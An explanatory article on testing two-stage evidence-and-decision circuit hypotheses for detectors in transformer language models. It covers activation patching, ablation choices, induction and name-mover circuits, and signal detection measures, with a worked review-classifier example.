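# Two-stage circuit hypotheses for detectors in transformers: early evidence, late decision

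## Attention heads, circuits and detectors

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score to every possible next token. A transformer acts as a detector when it answers a yes-or-no question about its input, such as whether the brackets in a line of code balance, or about its own internal state. "Detector" can also refer to a single behaviour of a model that does many other things.

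A common hypothesis divides a detector's work into two stages. Earlier components pick up signs that the condition holds (the evidence stage), and later components combine those signs and set the answer (the decision stage). From outside, almost anything that takes in information and gives an answer fits this description, so the hypothesis has content only when it specifies particular parts of the network. The vocabulary for doing so comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal mechanisms produce its behaviour.

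### Inside a transformer

Suppose a restaurant uses a language model to sort reviews. The model reads "The soup was not good. Complaint?" and has to answer "Yes" or "No".

Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers that stands for the token and its position. This vector is the first entry in the residual stream at that position, a running sum that every component reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. With $e$ for the starting vector, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ for what the attention heads and the MLP of layer $l$ add, the stream at the end is

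$$x_{\text{final}} = e + \sum_l (a_l + m_l).$$

The model then compares the stream at the last position (here, the question mark after "Complaint") with a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary. This produces the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities.

An attention head moves information between positions. Where it looks and what it copies are separate matters. At each position the head computes a query from the residual stream and matches it against keys computed from that position and the earlier ones. The quality of each match sets a weight $A_{ij}$, the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. Two other matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what the head takes from position $j$ and how it writes this into the stream at $i$:

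$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j.$$

In the review, an attention head at "good" could put most of its attention on "not" and add a negation signal to the residual stream at "good".

An MLP uses only the information at its own position. Once the residual stream at "good" holds both the word's meaning and a signal that the word is negated, though, an MLP can combine them into a new feature, such as "poor quality". A later head can then copy this feature to the last position, where it raises the logit for "Yes".

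The soup example is invented, but Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar route in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in *How Language Models Process Negation*. They used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Attention in early layers moved information about "not" to the word it negates, and by layer 4 a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the activations there whether the prompt had a negation. Attention in the middle layers, peaking around layer 14 in Llama, then carried a combined meaning to the end of the prompt. For "not gas", this pushed the output towards "solid". Later MLPs raised the scores of the matching answers.

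The models still did badly because later processing can override good evidence inside a model. Llama preferred the right answer on only 50.5% of negated prompts. Certain heads in the middle-to-late layers favoured words that merely go with the negated one, such as "a bird" for an animal that cannot fly. When the researchers let heads from a chosen layer onwards attend only to the first token and the current one, accuracy rose to as much as 67.8%.

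### Why depth matters

A component can use only what earlier computation has written into the residual stream. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none can use another's output. If the answer depends on "not" and "good" together, one component has to combine them before a later one can use the result.

Not every detector needs this relay. A model that only has to detect words like "cold", "stale" and "rude" could have one head for each, all writing directly to the last position and each adding a little to "Yes". These contributions would add up in the residual stream, with no real decision stage. Zhou and colleagues draw the same contrast with factual recall: in a prompt about which country the Colosseum is in, "Colosseum" and "country" can each push the model towards "Italy" on their own, whereas "not" can push it towards an answer only after the model combines it with what it negates.

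Elhage and colleagues found an error caused by lack of depth in models with one attention layer and no MLPs. If a single head raised the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it also had to raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head matched "keep" with the preposition and "keep" with the final word separately, so it could not check all three words together.

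Proofs also show that some conditions need more than one step, or a much wider layer. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) cites results that a single-layer transformer of fixed size cannot recognise balanced brackets in arbitrarily long sequences. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) shows that, without MLPs, one layer with *k* heads cannot compute the parity of *k* + 1 bits (whether the number of ones is odd). These results don't establish how a model with dozens of layers arranges its steps, which may overlap or run side by side.

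### Reading a model and intervening on it

Researchers usually measure a detector's answer by the logit difference, which for the review is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, such as the effect of a component that only detects that a yes-or-no answer is due. A logit difference of 2 makes "Yes" about seven times as probable as "No".

Because the final stream is a sum, one can also measure how much each term contributes to that difference. Direct logit attribution does this by projecting a component's output onto the direction that separates "Yes" from "No", holding fixed the scaling that the model applies to the stream before this step. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) gives a clear example from a model that solves Sudoku puzzles, where one head lowers the logits of digits already present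 in a column and slightly raises those digits' logits in neighbouring columns. The method ignores effects that pass through later components. In a staged circuit, the head that moves "not" onto "good" might therefore score close to zero even though the answer depends on it.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off a model's activations, the numbers its components produce during a run. For example, one could train a probe on the stream at "good" to tell negated reviews from plain ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in activations. But finding information there is a weak result, because the model may never use it.

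In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe for true and false statements detects in Gemma-2-9B with what affects the model's answers. They broke the activations into thousands of candidate features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Subtracting 16 features that ranked high on both measures flipped 13% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for 16 random features. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in a vision model that counts objects, middle-layer activations at the objects influenced the answer although a probe could barely read the count from them.

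Researchers therefore have to intervene on the model. In activation patching, they save a component's output from one run and substitute it for the same component's output in another. The two inputs should differ only in the feature being tested. For example, "The soup was not good" can be paired with "The soup was very good", since their token positions line up. If patching one head's output from the "not" run into the "very" run moves the answer towards "Yes", that output carries information that distinguishes the two reviews.

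The components that activation patching locates depend on the choice of partner prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates components that process the language.

Ablation removes a component's contribution without necessarily targeting one difference. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. The choice can change the result. In the Sudoku model, mean ablation of one such head shifted the target logits by 1.43 and the control logits by only −0.17, which supports the attribution. In the soup detector, one might mean-ablate the head that attends to "not" and see whether the model stops flagging the review.

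A circuit is the set of components and connections that a researcher claims produces a behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy example that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer's MLP uses the combination of the two words to raise the logit for "Prize". The claim includes both the two components and the neuron's dependence on the head's output.

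### Induction heads

The first well-studied staged circuit in transformers has a similar structure. Elhage and colleagues found it in 2021 in small models with two attention layers and no MLPs. Suppose a text contains "Zoltan Brandt" and later "Zoltan" again. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "Brandt" attends one place back and records in the residual stream that "Zoltan" came before. In the second layer, a head at the later "Zoltan" forms a query that matches this record, attends to "Brandt" and copies it, so the model predicts "Brandt" as the next word. The researchers called the second-layer head an induction head.

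The order matters because "Brandt" and the second "Zoltan" have nothing in common until the first head has run. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves more generally that a one-layer model would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer model that can solve the task. The heads also worked on repeated strings of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help.

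Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then examined 34 models and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. They argued that induction heads might drive most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. Their evidence was causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zero-ablating the induction heads cut models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences, while zero-ablating as many random heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance, so it had some other mechanism. One candidate is a kind of head that Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, which copies whole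 words or concepts in parallel with the heads that copy token by token.

### Indirect object identification

The circuit described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) made staged explanations standard in the field. The paper studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, trained on ordinary text, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct answer is the indirect object, "Mary". The model gives the indirect object a higher logit than the subject in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average difference of 3.56.

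The researchers worked backwards from the logits with path patching, which changes only what one component sends to another. In their account, which follows the order in which the model runs, duplicate-token heads at the second "John" first attend to the earlier "John" and record that the name has occurred before and where. Induction heads supply the same kind of signal by a different route. At the end of the sentence, inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pick up this record and write it into the queries of the name-mover heads in layers 9 and 10, which attend to names and copy them. Because the inhibition heads steer the name-mover heads away from "John", they mostly copy "Mary".

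Wang and colleagues tested the link between the steps by patching in outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads from sentences with a different position signal. This produced at least 88% of the fall in logit difference caused by patching the inhibition heads directly. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position produced less than 8% of that fall. The connection therefore mainly carries information about where the repeated name first appeared.

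The full circuit has 26 heads and kept 87% of the model's logit difference when all the other heads were mean-ablated. This account is incomplete, since the researchers left the MLPs in place without explaining them. They also found backup heads that take over copying when the usual name movers are disabled. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, recovered the same main name movers by patching, so the late part of the circuit replicates well. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that the circuit reproduces few of the model's errors. Under mean ablation, it chose the same name as the full model on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. Restoring omitted heads at selected positions raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on fresh prompts.

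The model outputs a name, not a yes-or-no answer about repetition, so this circuit is hard to treat as a detector for repeated names with duplicate-token heads as the evidence stage and name movers as the decision stage. The inhibition heads could also belong to either stage. A model that does give a yes-or-no answer might have a clear handover from evidence to decision, but it might also add up many small contributions or settle the answer gradually over ten layers. When does a detector split into an evidence stage and a decision stage, and how would one know?

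## Stating a two-stage hypothesis so that it can fail

A causal graph is a compact way to write down a two-stage hypothesis so that an experiment can test it. Its nodes are quantities, and an arrow from one node to another means that changing the first would change the second. For a two-stage detector the graph is

$$x \to (e_1,\dots,e_n) \to S \to D \to y,$$

where $x$ is the input, each $e_i$ is a piece of evidence, $S$ is a quantity that combines the evidence, $D$ is the decision and $y$ is the answer. In the restaurant's review sorter, $e_1$ could be 1 when a review negates praise ("not good") and $e_2$ could be 1 when it contains a complaint word such as "cold". The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum with a threshold $t$:

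$$S = \sum_i w_i e_i, \qquad D = 1 \text{ if } S > t, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

The researcher then assigns each node to a part of the network. For example, $e_1$ might be what two particular heads write at "good", and $S$ what a later MLP writes at the last position. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes how to test such an assignment with interchange interventions. The researcher runs the graph on one input, sets a single node to the value it would have on another input, and computes the answer. The researcher then makes the matching swap inside the network. If the network's answer differs from the graph's, that counts against the hypothesis.

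Suppose both weights are 1 and the threshold is 0.5, so either kind of evidence is enough. Moving $e_1$ from "The soup was not good" into "The soup was very good" should change the answer to "Yes". Moving it into "The soup was very good but cold" should change nothing, because the answer is already "Yes". Predictions of no change are useful because a head that simply pushes towards "Yes" would also pass the first test.

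### What the graph claims

The graph makes five claims, and any of them can be false while the others hold.

The evidence components should carry the information the hypothesis assigns to them. If $e_1$ stands for negated praise, its heads should write different outputs for "not good" and "very good". If they write the same output for "not cold" as for "not good", they detect the word "not", and the hypothesis is wrong about what they carry.

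The hypothesis claims that the decision components combine the evidence. This claim fails if each of them responds to only one kind of evidence, or if an earlier component has already combined it. The hypothesis must also state the rule for combining evidence in advance, because the rule determines what an experiment should find. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes AND, OR and ADDER gates, which are different ways for several inputs to produce one output. It proves that corrupting activations in a normal run can recover every input to an AND or ADDER gate but not to an OR gate, while restoring normal activations in a corrupted run can recover every input to an OR or ADDER gate but not to an AND gate. In the review sorter, removing the negation signal from "not good, and cold" leaves the answer at "Yes", so a researcher who expected a sum might conclude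 that the negation heads do nothing.

Under a two-stage hypothesis, the evidence affects the answer mainly through the decision components. To test this, a researcher changes the evidence while holding the outputs of the decision components at their original values. If the answer still changes about as much as it does when those outputs are free to vary, the claim is false. The researcher should choose a number for "mainly" before seeing the result.

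Under a two-stage hypothesis, the model computes the evidence before it makes the decision. The hypothesis is refuted if the evidence component is in a later layer than the decision component it supposedly feeds. Finding the two in the right order does much less to confirm it, since a head in layer 5 and a head in layer 20 may be unrelated.

Under a two-stage hypothesis, different kinds of evidence converge on the same decision components, so ablating those components should weaken the effect of both "not good" and "cold". If "cold" still produces "Yes" after the ablation but "not good" does not, the model has two detectors that happen to share an answer word. The same test applies to a parenthesis checker, which needs evidence about both the number and the order of brackets.

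A hypothesis can pass its swap tests and still be wrong about the link between evidence and decision. Researchers often don't know which direction in the activations stands for a variable, so they train a method to find a direction whose swaps produce the right answers. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. A model might have one direction that separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and another that pushes the next verb towards singular or plural. The method can pick a direction halfway between the two. A swap along that direction turns the difference in gender into a push on the verb, so the model appears to choose between "is" and "are" by the gender of the subject. No competent model of English does that, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained swaps on Pythia-1B that had this effect.

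Sutter and colleagues also tested the natural hypothesis that Llama-3.1-8B, which gets 99.1% of two-digit additions right, has a variable for carrying the one. They trained a swap that changed the tens digit as this hypothesis predicts, so that 27 + 64 would come out as 81. But removing the two dimensions that the swap relied on only lowered accuracy to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they removed random pairs of dimensions. Models can compensate for a missing part, so the small drop isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the model hardly uses these dimensions when it adds.

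The same mistake is easy to make with a detector. The model may well have one direction that separates complaints from other reviews and another that pushes towards "Yes", without using the first to set the second.

### Rival structures

A two-stage hypothesis should also beat the other ways in which a transformer could reach the same answers.

| Structure | How the answer arises | Result that would favour it over two stages |
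|---|---|---|
| Direct votes | Each evidence head adds to the "Yes" or "No" logit itself | Evidence moves the answer as much as before when the researcher holds all later components fixed |
| Gradual accumulation | Many layers each shift the answer a little | No small group of components accounts for most of the effect |
| Longer chain | The result of one step determines what the next step looks for | Patching one supposed evidence component changes the output of another |
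| Parallel routes | Evidence reaches the answer through the decision components and also around them | Disabling the decision components removes only part of the effect |

Direct voting, for example by separate heads for "cold", "stale" and "rude", is the hardest alternative to distinguish from a two-stage circuit using only the model's outputs. The model answers "Yes" if the sum of the votes favours it, so there is a combined quantity and a threshold even though no component makes the decision. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found this kind of addition in factual recall. In prompts about which sport an athlete plays, some heads respond to the athlete, some to the relation "plays the sport of" and some to both. Each kind raises the scores of some wrong answers too, but their sum does better than any one kind alone.

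#### A task with votes and a task with two steps?

The structure may depend on what the model has to detect. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) trained small transformers with two layers of four heads each to classify points into two groups. The model sees 32 labelled points, each a list of 16 numbers, and has to say which group a new point comes from. The groups change between trials, so the model has to work out the difference between them from the examples. The best possible rule is known to be a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the new point is under each group.

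In Task A, the groups have the same spread but different means, $k+\mu$ and $k-\mu$. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda(x) = 2\mu^\top (x-k).$$

This is a weighted sum of the new point's coordinates, once the model has corrected for the shift $k$. In Task B, both groups have a mean of zero but different variances, $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_1^2$. With $d$ coordinates, the formula becomes

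$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{d}{2}\log\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}-\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}\right).$$

The answer now depends on the point's squared length, which no weighted sum of its coordinates can supply.

The models reached 78.3% accuracy on Task A and 83.0% on Task B, while a classifier given the true means and variances reached 84.6% and 84.0%. Chaudhry and Gadkari compared the direction in which each head writes with the direction that separates the two answers. In Task A, first-layer heads aligned strongly with the answer direction, with absolute cosines above 0.7 (1 is perfect alignment and 0 is none). In Task B, the first-layer values were below 0.26, and strong alignment appeared only in the second layer. They also decoded the residual stream after each layer as if it were the final layer's output, a technique called the logit lens.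 For Task A, the early readings already correlated with the true likelihood ratio. For Task B, the correlation stayed near zero until the final output.

Chaudhry and Gadkari's evidence, which they call correlational, does not establish that Task A produces direct votes and Task B a two-stage detector. They offer the voting account as a hypothesis and only suggest that the first layer in Task B computes intermediate quantities such as squared lengths. A low cosine means that a head writes little directly towards the answer, which is also true of a head that does nothing useful. To establish two stages in Task B, one would have to patch the first-layer heads and show that the second layer's contribution changes with them. For Task A, one would have to show that the first-layer heads keep their effect when the second layer can't respond to them.

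#### Accumulation over many layers

In a deeper model, the answer could also develop gradually. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026), which studies how models settle on answers to multiple-choice questions, reviews work in which early layers narrow the vocabulary and later layers refine the remaining candidates. Models also need more layers for tokens at the start of a factual statement than for tokens that follow naturally.

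A logit-lens curve alone is not enough to distinguish accumulation from two stages. The curve can rise smoothly under two stages if the decision stage spans several layers, and it can jump suddenly under accumulation if the components with the strongest direct votes are in the same layer. A better test is whether a small group of components responds to all the evidence and accounts for most of its effect.

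#### A chain of four steps

*A Implies B* (2024) describes a circuit that doesn't fit well into two stages. The researchers gave language models small logic problems. In one, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", the facts make A and D true and B false, and the question asks for the value of C. The model has to write a short proof, whose first word should be "A", since A being true makes C true. To produce that word, the model must find the right rule, find the facts relevant to it, and choose among them.

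The researchers changed the question from C to E, which changes the correct first word to "D", and patched activations from one version into the other. In Gemma-2-9B, which got about 83% of the proofs right, they found 13 important attention heads of four kinds:

- Rule-locating heads find the rule that the question is about. The main one, in layer 19, put over 85% of its attention on that rule's conclusion.
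- Rule-moving heads carry this information to the position where the answer begins.
- Fact-processing heads look up the relevant facts. One in layer 26 put about 60% of its attention on the correct fact's sentence.
- Decision heads pick out the answer. One in layer 30 put about 80% of its attention on the correct letter.

The researchers then let only these 13 heads run normally and froze all the others at their values from the other question. The model kept 94% of its usual logit difference. They repeated the test, also freezing one kind of head at a time. A score of 1 means the model favours the right answer as strongly as usual, and −1 means it favours the other question's answer just as strongly. The score fell to −0.97 without the rule-locating heads, −0.40 without the rule-moving heads, 0.17 without the fact-processing heads and −1.11 without the decision heads.

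Calling the first three kinds "evidence" and the last "decision" would hide a dependence among the first three. In the two-stage graph, the pieces of evidence don't depend on each other, but here what the fact-processing heads attend to depends on the rule that earlier heads have found. When the researchers patched only the queries of these heads from the run with the other question, the answer shifted strongly. Many ablations would still seem to support the two-stage label, because removing either group breaks the behaviour.

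The larger Gemma-2-27B has the same four kinds of head, but some of its fact-processing heads also affect the output without going through the decision heads. This parallel route makes "mainly through the decision components" a matter of degree. A detector can also work well without clearly separate stages. Three-layer models trained only on this task solved it almost perfectly with much less separation between the steps, and a simple linear readout could already recover part of the answer by the second layer.

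### Sensitivity and criterion

The two-stage idea also makes predictions about a detector's errors. A review sorter that misses many complaints may be unable to tell them apart from other reviews, or it may tell them apart but need too much evidence before it answers "Yes". Accuracy doesn't distinguish these problems. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark in which a model must decide whether to call a tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but Gemma rarely called the tool and Phi called it most of the time.

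Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of human perception, separates the two problems. As *Beyond detection rate* explains in its primer, each case produces some amount of evidence on a single scale, and the observer answers "Yes" when that amount exceeds a criterion. The evidence is noisy, so the cases with a signal and the cases without one form two overlapping distributions. A "Yes" when the signal is present is a hit, and a "Yes" when it is absent is a false alarm. With hit rate $H$ and false-alarm rate $F$,

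$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,].$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so $z(0.5)=0$, $z(0.84)\approx 1$ and $z(0.16)\approx -1$. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A positive $c$ means a bias towards "No".

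Suppose the review sorter's combined quantity $S$ averages 0 for ordinary reviews and 2 for complaints, with a spread of 1 in both groups and a threshold at 1. The sorter then catches 84% of complaints and wrongly flags 16% of ordinary reviews. From this starting point, we could either lower the threshold to 0 or damage the evidence so that the average for complaints halves while the threshold stays at 1.

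| Case | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ | $c$ | Threshold on $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lower threshold | 98% | 50% | 2.1 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Damaged evidence | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | +0.5 | 1 |

With equal numbers of complaints and other reviews, the sorter's accuracy falls from 84% to 74% if the threshold is lowered, or to 67% if the evidence is damaged. But lowering the threshold leaves $d'$ at about 2 (the small difference is due to rounding the percentages), while damaging the evidence halves it.

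In the last row, the threshold stayed at 1, but the criterion $c$ moved to +0.5 because it is measured from the midpoint between the distributions, which moved. This change could be mistaken for the detector becoming more cautious. *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* therefore distinguishes $c$ from an absolute criterion, which is $-z(F)$ when ordinary reviews are centred on 0 with a spread of 1. In the example, the absolute criterion is 1 both before and after the damage.

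A language model's criterion can shift without much change in its sensitivity. Dong and colleagues added a direction to the residual stream (a steering vector) that made models readier to act, then trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves. The criterion moved towards acting in all four, and sensitivity didn't change significantly in any of them. The researchers had chosen the steering strength partly to keep sensitivity steady, so the result doesn't show that the criterion usually moves without sensitivity. Training on correct answers raised sensitivity and also moved the criterion. For refusals, where refusing an unsafe request is a hit and refusing a safe one is a false alarm, *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) finds that system prompts change the criterion more than sensitivity.

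### From error rates to components

This suggests that damage to the evidence stage should lower $d'$, and that a change to the decision threshold should move the criterion without changing $d'$. These are useful first predictions for an ablation, but confirming them wouldn't prove which stage a component belongs to.

A change in the evidence can shift the measured criterion even when the threshold stays fixed. If one evidence head begins to write a weak complaint signal for every review, all values of $S$ rise by the same amount, and the sorter outputs "Yes" more often, just as it would if its threshold had dropped. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* makes this point about human observers. Signal detection theory locates the criterion only relative to the internal evidence, so we have to measure the evidence itself to tell which of them moved.

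A model's preference for a particular answer word also affects the criterion. Dong and colleagues separated this preference from reluctance to act by reversing the question, for instance by asking whether using a tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant "act". For four of the 16 models they tested this way, an apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for saying "No". The yes-bias objection to experiments on injected concepts concerns the opposite preference, for saying "Yes".

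Conversely, $d'$ can change even when the evidence doesn't. The simple formula assumes that evidence varies equally in both groups, but *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found unequal variation in all three language models it tested. In the instruction-tuned models, the ratio of the two spreads was between 0.52 and 0.63. Suppose that ordinary reviews vary 0.6 times as much as complaints, and the averages of $S$ are still 0 and 2. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 then reduces the calculated $d'$ from 1.6 to 1.2 without changing the evidence. Cacioli also found that changing the temperature, a setting that rescales the final logits before the model picks a word, affected both sensitivity and criterion.

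Noise in the decision itself can have a similar effect. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* found that people's sensitivity was lower with a biased criterion than with an unbiased one in nine of ten experimental comparisons.

Models can answer badly even when the relevant information is present. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. In the base models, before any training as assistants, probes at the last position separated true from false statements perfectly. But the OLMo 2 base model's answers had a $d'$ of only 0.80, and the Apertus base model's had a $d'$ of −0.88, meaning it tended to favour "True" more for the false statements. Fine-tuning on example dialogues raised these values to 3.36 and 4.54, while the probes' performance stayed at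 its maximum.

The probes and $d'$ suggested a fault in the decision stage of both models, but patching also implicated the evidence stage in OLMo 2. Laubrock patched the residual stream of each fine-tuned model into its base model, at different layers and positions. In Apertus, the positions after the statement carried 96% of the improvement by layer 10, and the statement's own positions never carried more than 23%, which is consistent with a fault in how the model reads out its evidence. In OLMo 2, the statement's own positions carried 82% of the improvement at layer 12, and the positions after it carried nearly all of it only from layer 16. Much of the repair in OLMo 2 therefore changed how the model encoded the negated statement, which is the job of an evidence stage.

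## Choosing inputs and interventions that test each stage

Patching located a fault in OLMo 2 that had seemed, from the error rates, to lie elsewhere. But a patching result depends on which inputs the researcher pairs, how they measure the answer, what they substitute for a removed signal, and in which direction they make the swap. A bad choice can lead them to miss a real stage or infer one that doesn't exist.

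### Input pairs

A researcher who tests only "The soup was not good" and "The soup was very good" can't tell a head that detects negated praise from one that responds to any "not". Adding the pair "not bad" and "very bad" helps, because in that pair the review with "not" is the one that isn't a complaint. If a head simply pushes towards "Yes" when it sees "not", its effect averages out over both pairs. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) suggests the same method for prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger. Asking which is smaller in half the prompts cancels a preference for common animal names, and swapping the order of the animals cancels a preference for the most recent word.

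Tests of a detector should include the same control for position, with the complaint early in some reviews and late in others. To control for answer bias, the researcher can reverse the question, as Dong and colleagues did, so that the same complaint calls for "Yes" after "Complaint?" and "No" after "Satisfied?". This should change the sign of an evidence head's effect on the logit difference between "Yes" and "No". A component that simply favours "Yes" will have the same effect under both questions.

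The two inputs in a pair can also be too similar. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ranked the heads of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task using two kinds of partner prompt. One kind still repeated a name but changed which one, and the other had three different names. With the first kind, none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26. With the second, all four did, and one came second. To test a detector, one input in each pair has to fail the condition it detects, or the heads that detect that condition may seem to have no effect.

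Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using prompts with narrow differences to search for components, and a wide range of prompts that vary every part of the hypothesis to confirm a circuit.

### Measures of the answer

The logit difference is the best default because it registers small changes that don't flip the answer, but it doesn't show which of the two logits moved. If "No" is ahead and a patch damages the model so badly that all its scores become similar, the difference moves towards "Yes" without any complaint signal. Probabilities are also flawed because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, the same rise of 2 in a logit can add 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the starting point.

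Accuracy changes only when an answer flips. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) tested GPT-2 small on a copying task, where it scored 99.5%, and on arithmetic, where it scored 0%. Accuracy on arithmetic could not fall further, and on the copying task the model could lose a lot of confidence before any answer changed. The log-probability of the right answer still varied on both tasks.

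Hit and false-alarm rates also change only when answers flip, but together they distinguish a shifted criterion from lost sensitivity, which an average over complaints alone can't do. Suppose the logit difference averages +2 for complaints and −2 for ordinary reviews, with a spread of 1 in each group. One ablation lowers both averages by 1, and another moves both 1 closer to zero. Both ablations reduce the complaint average to +1, but the first shifts the criterion and lowers the false-alarm rate, while the second reduces sensitivity and raises that rate.

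| Ablation | Complaints | Ordinary reviews | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | −2 | 98% | 2% |
| Lowers both | +1 | −3 | 84% | 0.1% |
| Moves both towards zero | +1 | −1 | 84% | 16% |

Someone who tests only complaints will see the same result for both ablations, although only the second lowers sensitivity.

The raw logit of the right answer is a riskier measure, because adding the same number to every logit changes it but leaves the probabilities the same. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, recommends it as the main indicator. When Xu zero-ablated nine heads of Pythia 1B, the right word's logit fell by 3.00, but the model's loss, which depends on the probability it gives to the right word, rose by only 0.05. Xu attributes the gap to later layers that make up for the missing heads. A simpler explanation would be that nearly all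 the logits fell together. Accuracy dropped from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the heads matter, but probably less than the fall of 3.00 suggests.

### Ways to remove a signal

Zero ablation can give a component an output it never normally produces. If a head writes a large constant vector for every review and a small extra signal for complaints, zeroing the head's output removes both. Later components that rely on the constant may then fail for reasons unrelated to complaints.

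Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a component's output, but the average may also be a state that no input produces. For example, if a head writes (1, 0) for "not good" and (0, 1) for "very good", its average over equal numbers of each is (0.5, 0.5). The average also depends on the dataset. If half the reviews contain a complaint cue of strength 1, mean ablation leaves a cue of strength 0.5 in every review, which could be right at the decision threshold.

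Resampling ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input, usually a random one. The component can produce the replacement value, but that value may conflict with the rest of the run. For example, the head's output may now encode "very" while the residual stream still contains "not". A random review may also contain the evidence that the researcher wants to remove, so for a detector it is better to draw the replacement from reviews without that evidence.

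Adding random noise to the input can be worse than any of these. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared it with swapping one name for another on the indirect-object task. Under noise, one of GPT-2 small's duplicate-token heads appeared to hurt the model's performance, although it helps on normal prompts. The noise had largely removed the head's attention to the earlier copy of the name, so it had broken the evidence head that the experiment was supposed to measure.

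It also helps to check that the code removes the intended component. Huang found that an existing program zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads. Across all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the effects the program measured had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of a correct zero ablation. The two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

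### Patching in both directions

A researcher can remove evidence by patching from a run without it into a run with it, or insert evidence by patching the other way. Heimersheim and Nanda call these noising and denoising. Removal tests whether the signal is necessary for the behaviour, and insertion tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give completely different results, for example when a detector has two cues.

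In the review sorter, negated praise and complaint words each have a weight of 1, so $S$ is the number of cues present.

| Run | $S$ | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues present | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Remove one of them | 1 | Yes | No |
| Neither cue present | 0 | No | No |
| Insert one | 1 | Yes | No |

Removing one cue from an input with two, or inserting one into an input with none, leaves the sorter with exactly one cue, so it gives the same answer after either patch. Whether the patch flips the answer depends on the original run the researcher compares it with. At a threshold of 0.5, only the insertion flips the answer, while at 1.5 only the removal does.

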